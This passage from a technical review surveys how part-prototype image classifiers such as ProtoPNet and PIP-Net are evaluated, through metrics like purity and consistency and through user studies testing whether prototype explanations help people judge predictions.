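The single-deletion test only approximates each part's importance, because it removes one part at a time. If a network can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail, removing just one may barely change the score, and the test would rate both as unimportant. FunnyBirds images are also much simpler than real photographs.

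Even so, FunnyBirds has one clear advantage over CUB because it gives the exact outline of every part. Turbé and colleagues criticise the use of fixed-size boxes on CUB, where a single point represents a whole wing. They adapted the consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds' outlines and found problems with correctness and contrastivity in several prototype networks besides ProtoPNet.

### Twelve properties and 22 metrics

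Nauta and Seifert organise the evaluation of part-prototype networks around the Co-12, twelve properties of a good explanation:

- **Content:** correctness (faithfulness to the model), completeness (how much of its behaviour the explanation covers), consistency (the same explanation when training is repeated), continuity (similar explanations for similar inputs), contrastivity (different explanations for different outcomes) and covariate complexity (how hard the features are to understand).
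- **Presentation:** compactness (size), composition (format) and confidence (information about uncertainty).
- **User:** context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) and controllability (whether the user can change the explanation).

The term "consistency" can cause confusion because Huang and colleagues' consistency score measures whether a prototype keeps to one body part, while "consistency" in the Co-12 concerns repeated training. The Co-12 places what Huang and colleagues measure under covariate complexity.

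In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller cover five of the twelve properties and provide a library of 22 metrics, 13 of them new. They compared ProtoPNet, a pruned ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all with ResNet-50 backbones, on CUB, Stanford Cars, NICO and AwA2. They split NICO so that animals appeared against different backgrounds in training and testing, and on AwA2 the networks predicted visible attributes of animals. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four training runs. A prototype counts as active if its score is more than a tenth of the highest prototype score in the image.

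| Network | CUB accuracy | Prototypes in use, CUB | Active per image, CUB | Active per image, NICO | Zero weights in last layer, NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3% | 2,000 | 1,348 ± 147 | 15.6 ± 3.8 | 60.3 ± 8.5% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 ± 1.8% | 1,892 ± 16 | 1,262 ± 132 | 15.7 ± 3.8 | 55.1 ± 15.8% |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2% | 205 | 168 ± 15 | 3.4 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 0.7% |
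| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6% | 858 ± 77 | 68 ± 0.3 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 98.9 ± 0.9% |

Which network is most compact depends on the metric. On CUB, ProtoPool has the fewest prototypes overall, but PIP-Net has the fewest active in one image. On NICO, PIP-Net has the most zero weights and also the most active prototypes. Both NICO results can hold because the count of active prototypes includes those with zero weight, which contribute nothing to the decision.

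Other metrics also conflict. PIP-Net's prototypes matched the most distinct locations, but ProtoPNet's overlapped least with the background on CUB. For ProtoPool, more stable prototype rankings did not always mean more stable class rankings. Janusz and colleagues report a similar conflict on the spatial misalignment benchmark, where InfoDisent's highlighted regions barely moved while its accuracy fell by 16 points.

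All the networks scored low for keeping to one body part, and PIP-Net scored far below its published purity, partly because purity uses only the ten best patches. Schlinge and colleagues' formula also averages the shares of all the parts, whereas Huang and colleagues' takes the largest. In the five-image example, the eye, beak, crown and wing have shares of 80%, 40%, 20% and 20%. These average 40%, although Huang and colleagues would call the prototype consistent.

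The networks were also 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on CUB and Stanford Cars than in their original papers, and their set-up differed. PIP-Net, for example, had a grid of 7 by 7 cells instead of 28 by 28. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these networks under a common set-up than about the best each design can do.

### Variation between training runs

Some differences in Schlinge and colleagues' results are smaller than the variation between runs. On CUB, pruning reduced ProtoPNet's ratio of negative to positive weights from 0.25 ± 0.19 to 0.19 ± 0.13, which they interpret as an improvement. On Stanford Cars, the ratio rose from 0.10 to 0.15. On AwA2, the pruned network's accuracy was 40.6 ± 8.5% and ProtoPool's was 46.3 ± 6.5%, so four runs are not enough to rank the two reliably. Each run also trained on a different part of the data, so random initialisation is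 not the only source of variation.

Hesse and colleagues retrained three ordinary networks and found that the average FunnyBirds score changed by at most 0.039. Scores on individual tests changed by up to 0.126, so small differences on a single test deserve little weight. They did not run this check on ProtoPNet.

Two runs can also get the same score with different prototypes. For example, one might learn heads and the other wings, with equal purity. Nauta and Seifert therefore recommend comparing the explanations themselves across runs. They cite an analysis in which ProtoPool's classes shared prototypes in nearly the same way in each run, but those prototypes could still show different parts.

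### What a high score can hide

Metrics based on part annotations favour prototypes that match named body parts. A prototype for fine dark streaks might match the breast of one sparrow and the back of another, so it would score badly for consistency even though a birdwatcher would recognise the streaks as a real feature. Nauta and Seifert make the same point about prototypes that represent a colour, texture or shape. These metrics can also be too generous, because a prototype whose box always lands on the beak would score well even if its similarity score depended on pixels elsewhere.

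Purity also doesn't show whether one part is spread over many prototypes. Nauta and Seifert mention inverse purity, which checks whether all patches of one concept belong to the same prototype. On PartImageNet, a collection of photographs with outlined object parts, Pardyl and colleagues found that ProtoQuant had the highest purity of the models trained without class labels, at 82.1%. But it scored only 7.3% on a measure of whether a concept covers the same part in every image, compared with 16.3% for DisParQ. This may be because ProtoQuant's 2,048 concepts divided the parts into many small, pure groups.

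The purity, consistency and stability scores do not depend on a prototype's weight in the decision. Suppose a network has 1,000 prototypes, of which 300 are consistent. Adding 1,000 consistent prototypes with zero weight would raise the consistency score from 30% to 65% without changing any prediction. Weighting each prototype by its average contribution to the class score would prevent this increase.

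Researchers now use these scores to promote new models. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points above earlier work on four backbones, and larger gains in stability. These gains may be real, and Huang and colleagues did not train their network on part annotations. But once a score guides a model's design, a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations have improved in other ways.

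### Agreement with human judgements

Metrics and human judgments agree most clearly for TesNet, which had the highest consistency of the five earlier networks and the highest acceptance rates in Davoodi and colleagues' user study. They agree poorly for the other networks. People accepted more of ProtoPNet's matches than ProtoPool's or Deformable ProtoPNet's, though ProtoPNet was less consistent than either. They also accepted most of ProtoTree's prototypes as clear parts, although ProtoTree had the lowest consistency of all. These results do not contradict each other, because each team trained its own networks and a prototype can show a clear part in its own picture while matching different parts in other images.

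Pardyl and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they measured the same types of model that their 120 participants judged. In the region-matching task, DisParQ came first, followed by PIP-Net and then CFM, a model that names its concepts in words. Purity on CUB gives the same order, with 54.5% for DisParQ, 37.3% or 47.0% for PIP-Net depending on the training stage, and 16.1% for CFM. But CFM scores better than PIP-Net on whether a concept covers the same part in every PartImageNet image. With only three models, a metric has a one in six chance of matching the participants' order by luck.

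Nauta and Seifert warn that scores calculated from annotations have correlated poorly with people's behaviour in several user studies. In one of them, which tested heatmaps rather than prototypes, the heatmap's accuracy in locating the object had almost no relation to participants' confidence when they predicted the model's output. For prototypes, Nauta and Seifert suggest an intruder test, in which people see several patches that match a prototype and one that does not, and try to pick the odd one out. In an earlier experiment with concepts from another method, 97% to 99% of answers were correct, so the intruder would have to be fairly similar to the other patches for the test to separate good prototypes from mediocre ones.

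Most of the other metrics have not been compared with people's judgments or performance. Huang and colleagues present their scores as an objective alternative to user studies, and Schlinge and colleagues tested their 22 metrics without human participants. It is therefore unknown whether people better understand the explanations of networks with higher stability scores or fewer active prototypes.

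## Tests of whether prototype explanations help people

Few metrics have a known link to how people use an explanation, so the direct evidence comes from experiments with users. These experiments measure different kinds of help. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow and displays ten pairs of image fragments. A user may work out from the fragments which species the network chose, but not whether the choice is correct. Even a user who can often tell whether the network is correct may not make better decisions with the fragments than with the label alone. The fragments may also lead users to accept incorrect predictions.

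### Guessing what the model predicted

Davoodi and colleagues asked online workers to guess which class a model had chosen for a photograph. The workers saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, with the matching regions outlined. They judged 607 such sets of prototypes from five networks.

| Network | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
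| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

Participants could answer most of these questions without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence score, scaled so that the strongest match had 100%. The instructions explained that the choice depended on how similar and how frequent the prototypes were. If the class numbers began 17, 17, 42, 17, a participant could answer 17 from the numbers alone. ProtoPool's prototypes are shared by many classes, so each one came with three class numbers, which makes it much harder to count how often each class appears.

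Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten prototypes alone led the model to the same decision. This is reasonable for a display of ten prototypes, but it leaves out the harder cases. On CUB, it would exclude about 88% of ProtoPool's decisions. The high scores therefore show that people can follow the final sum when it is short and labelled, but they don't show that people understand the matches. In Ma and colleagues' two-option test, people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations did no better than guessing. *EPIC* (2025), which extracts prototypes from already trained classifiers, reports a similar two-class test in which participants did better than chance.

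People can learn from the pictures only if they recognise what a prototype stands for. Pardyl and colleagues tested this with 120 people. Each question showed several image patches for one concept and a new photograph with four marked regions. Participants had to choose the region that the model had matched with the concept, or "None of the above".

| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | PartImageNet | All |
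|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| PIP-Net | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 60.1% |
| CFM | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |

Guessing would be right at most 25% of the time, so people learned something from all three models. DisParQ clearly led overall but barely beat PIP-Net on birds, even though its purity there was at least seven points higher. Even with DisParQ, participants misread nearly a third of the concepts. They never saw a prediction, so the study does not test whether recognising a concept helps people judge a model's predictions.

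### Belief in right and wrong predictions

Kim and colleagues' HIVE project, which also collected the similarity ratings discussed earlier, had 950 participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. It tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree alongside two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions important to a prediction, and BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions. Participants in the bird studies did not see the species names, so they could not rely on what they knew about birds.

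In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether it was correct.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Participants distinguished correct from incorrect predictions slightly better with ProtoPNet's explanations than with BagNet's, and much better than with those of the other two methods. Their confidence ratings also differed most with ProtoPNet, averaging 3.0 for correct predictions and 2.4 for incorrect ones. Still, they judged more than half of its incorrect predictions to be correct. Participants varied so much that this figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so it is consistent with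 random guessing.

A difference of 19.6 points may not be enough to make people's judgements useful. If a network classified 80 of 100 photographs correctly, users judging at the rates in the table would accept about 59 of the 80 correct predictions and reject about 9 of the 20 mistakes. They would judge about 68 of the 100 predictions correctly, while someone who accepted every prediction would judge 80 correctly. Using the explanations to overrule this network would help only if accepting a mistake did much more harm than rejecting a correct prediction.

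Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes. But the study had no group without explanations, and such a group would have had nothing to judge because the species names were hidden. It therefore shows that people believed too many wrong predictions, but not that the prototypes made them more trusting.

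### Choosing among four explanations

In HIVE's main test, the distinction task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Participants succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

These figures cover only photographs that the model classified correctly. The model's choice was therefore the correct answer, so participants could succeed by picking the most convincing explanation, without detecting any mistake. When the model was wrong, the success rate fell to 26.4% with GradCAM, about the same as guessing, and to 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues report no such figures for the prototype networks. GradCAM's lead over ProtoPNet is therefore not evidence that heatmaps are better for catching errors.

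Participants also saw simplified explanations, because pilot studies had shown the full versions were too complicated. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out most technical details and kept the pairs of prototypes and matching regions. For ProtoTree, they showed the model's decisions up to the last two nodes. Participants then judged whether the prototype at each of the last two nodes was present, and their answers led to one of four species. A success rate of 33.8% over two judgements corresponds to agreeing with the network about 58% of the time at each node.

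Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so the tree itself was apparently not the problem. In another version of the agreement task, participants looked for the first step in ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with. Their accuracy was 52.8%, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, which is not how these networks reach a decision. This does hide part of the calculation, but it also makes participants rely on the resemblance between the fragments, as a "this looks like that" explanation requires. The two sets of results are compatible if people can add up labelled evidence but have trouble judging its quality from the pictures.

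### Preference for a model that explains itself

At the end of each HIVE study, participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just used. On average, including the studies of heatmaps, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 points for an automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. Most recent prototype networks trail ordinary classifiers by much less than that, so these participants would presumably accept the loss of accuracy.

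This preference does not show that the explanations were worth the trade-off, because similar participants had believed more than half of the wrong predictions with all four methods. They also seem to have overestimated how well they understood the methods. Their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned their scores, on a scale where 3 means fair and 4 means good. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said they had expected to do worse. Nauta and Seifert cite an earlier experiment with a prototype model for text and tables, in which people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how well they could anticipate the model's output.

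Explanations also take time to read. The ProtoPNet studies lasted 13.6 minutes on average and the GradCAM studies 6.9 minutes.

### Retrieved photographs and the decision to accept

Trials with retrieved training images come closer to a real decision because participants see the predicted label, and these trials can compare people who see explanations with people who don't. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay participants. Everyone saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, then decided whether the label was right. One group also saw the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's feature space.

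On ImageNet, participants who saw these neighbours judged 76.1% of the labels correctly, compared with 72.4% for those who saw only the confidence. The reported tests show a significant advantage for the neighbours over two kinds of heatmap, but not over confidence alone. On photographs of dog breeds, the neighbours significantly lowered accuracy, from 61.7% to 57.2%. One likely reason is that the neighbours always came from the predicted breed, so when the label was wrong, participants saw the dogs of the wrong breed that looked most like the one in the photograph.

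Before each question, all participants also saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The trial therefore compared similar examples with random ones, rather than with no examples. Two thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong, so trusting it was a poor strategy. Half of the wrong labels were for photographs that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

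In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested their patch-matching classifiers in a similar way, with about 60 people per method for each dataset. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr display up to five neighbours with boxes around the matched patches, while plain kNN displays the neighbours without boxes. Half of the predictions were wrong. (Two of the percentages in the last two columns follow from the group's average and the other column.)

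| Display | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, CUB | Wrong bird labels rejected | Correct bird labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 81.6% | 65.5% | 41.2% | 89.9% |
| kNN neighbours | 75.8% | 64.8% | 33.2% | 96.3% |
| EMD-Corr | 78.9% | 67.6% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| CHM-Corr | 77.2% | 69.7% | 53.5% | 86.0% |

On ImageNet, people did best with no explanation. On bird images, neighbours shown without marked patches made people more likely to accept a label whether it was right or wrong, a sign of excessive trust. Marked patches made people more sceptical, so they caught more mistakes but also rejected more correct labels.

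However, each group judged a different classifier, and some classifiers' mistakes may have been easier to spot. The fairest comparison is between people who saw the same classifier's neighbours with and without the boxes. On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by 4.0 points for CHM-Corr and 3.5 points for EMD-Corr, both statistically significant. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. They may help most where the classes differ in small details. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that people became suspicious when a box marked background. If so, even a poor match would be informative.

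### What the test's error rate hides

The best display depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In the 2022 trial, half of the labels were wrong, but outside the trial kNN misclassifies about 15% of CUB photographs and CHM-Corr about 17%. If people behaved as they did in the trial, for every 100 birds kNN users would miss about 10 mistakes and reject 3 correct labels, while CHM-Corr users would miss about 8 mistakes and reject 12 correct labels. The kNN users, who were more trusting, would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 81% for CHM-Corr users. CHM-Corr's display would be better only if missing a mistake did far more harm than rejecting a correct label.

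Nguyen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the classifier decided the photographs it was confident about and people decided the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points over the classifiers alone. The gain did not depend on explanations, since the ordinary classifier without them gained 2.5 points and had the highest final accuracy, 88.6%. On birds, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.8, and the ordinary classifier again had the highest final accuracy.

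### Neighbours from competing classes

If all the neighbours come from the predicted class, users cannot directly see whether another class fits better. *PCNN* therefore retrieves neighbours from several of the most probable classes. In a trial with bird photographs, this raised participants' accuracy at telling right from wrong predictions from 54.6% to 64.6%. People who saw neighbours from only the top class did well when the prediction was correct and worse when it was wrong, much like the kNN users in the 2022 trial.

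Prototype displays that show evidence only for the winning class may have the same weakness. In *EPIC*'s other user study, participants were generally confident in correct predictions but had trouble identifying incorrect ones. ProtoPNet already computes the best matches for the second-ranked class, so adding them would be easy, although a longer display might confuse people. The gain with PCNN comes from whole photographs, so it may not carry over to small fragments whose meaning people often misread.

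### Anticipating a driving agent's failures

People may also want to predict when a system will fail. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) studied an agent that drives a car in a simple racing game. Their network compares the current scene with one stored scene for each type of action, such as braking or turning left, and uses the similarities to choose an action. Their method selects the stored scenes automatically, whereas people picked them for an earlier version of the network.

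Twenty-five participants saw these prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups rated how likely the car was to drive safely in 20 scenes. Ten of the scenes came from the ordinary game, where the car drove safely, and ten from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed.

The groups gave similar ratings to the safe scenes. In the failure scenes, people who saw prototypes gave ratings closer to the truth, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. These results are more encouraging than those on bird photographs, but Vamshi and Yang present the ratings only as plots and report no significance test.

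The design also leaves unclear what people learned from the prototypes. Because the agent failed in every unfamiliar scene and was safe in every ordinary one, participants who had seen pictures of ordinary roads could succeed by noticing that a scene looked unusual, without understanding how the agent chose its actions. Noticing unusual scenes would still be useful as a warning. A stricter test would include unfamiliar scenes that the agent handles well and ordinary ones in which it fails.

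### Participants, baselines and missing comparisons

None of these trials compared people who saw only a part-prototype network's labelled prediction with people who also saw its prototypes, so they cannot establish whether ProtoPNet's explanations improve decisions. HIVE supports the more modest conclusion that the explanations contain some information about whether a prediction is right, but that people who see them still believe many wrong predictions. The trials with retrieved photographs had better comparison groups, and in those trials the benefit depended on the task and the display. Das and colleagues report that their text model's explanations helped non-experts recognise propaganda, at least when the model was fairly accurate. But no group in that study saw the predictions without the examples, so it cannot show whether the examples helped more than the predictions alone.

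The small samples matter most when methods score close together. With 50 people per method, HIVE can show that ProtoPNet's 54.5% is above chance, but the 2-point difference between ProtoPNet and BagNet in the agreement task could easily be noise. Screening also made some groups unlike ordinary users. In the 2022 trial, only people who answered all five screening questions correctly could take the bird test.

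Most participants knew little about the subject they were judging. Unlike an ornithologist, a lay person may not know whether a resemblance between two wings identifies a species or is common to many. Experts might therefore catch more mistakes, or they might need the explanation less. Kim and colleagues name the lack of domain experts as a limitation of HIVE. The 2021 trial included 11 experts, who found neighbours significantly more useful than GradCAM heatmaps, but their expertise was in AI. The medical students in Song and colleagues' ECG study had relevant training but never had to catch a wrong diagnosis.
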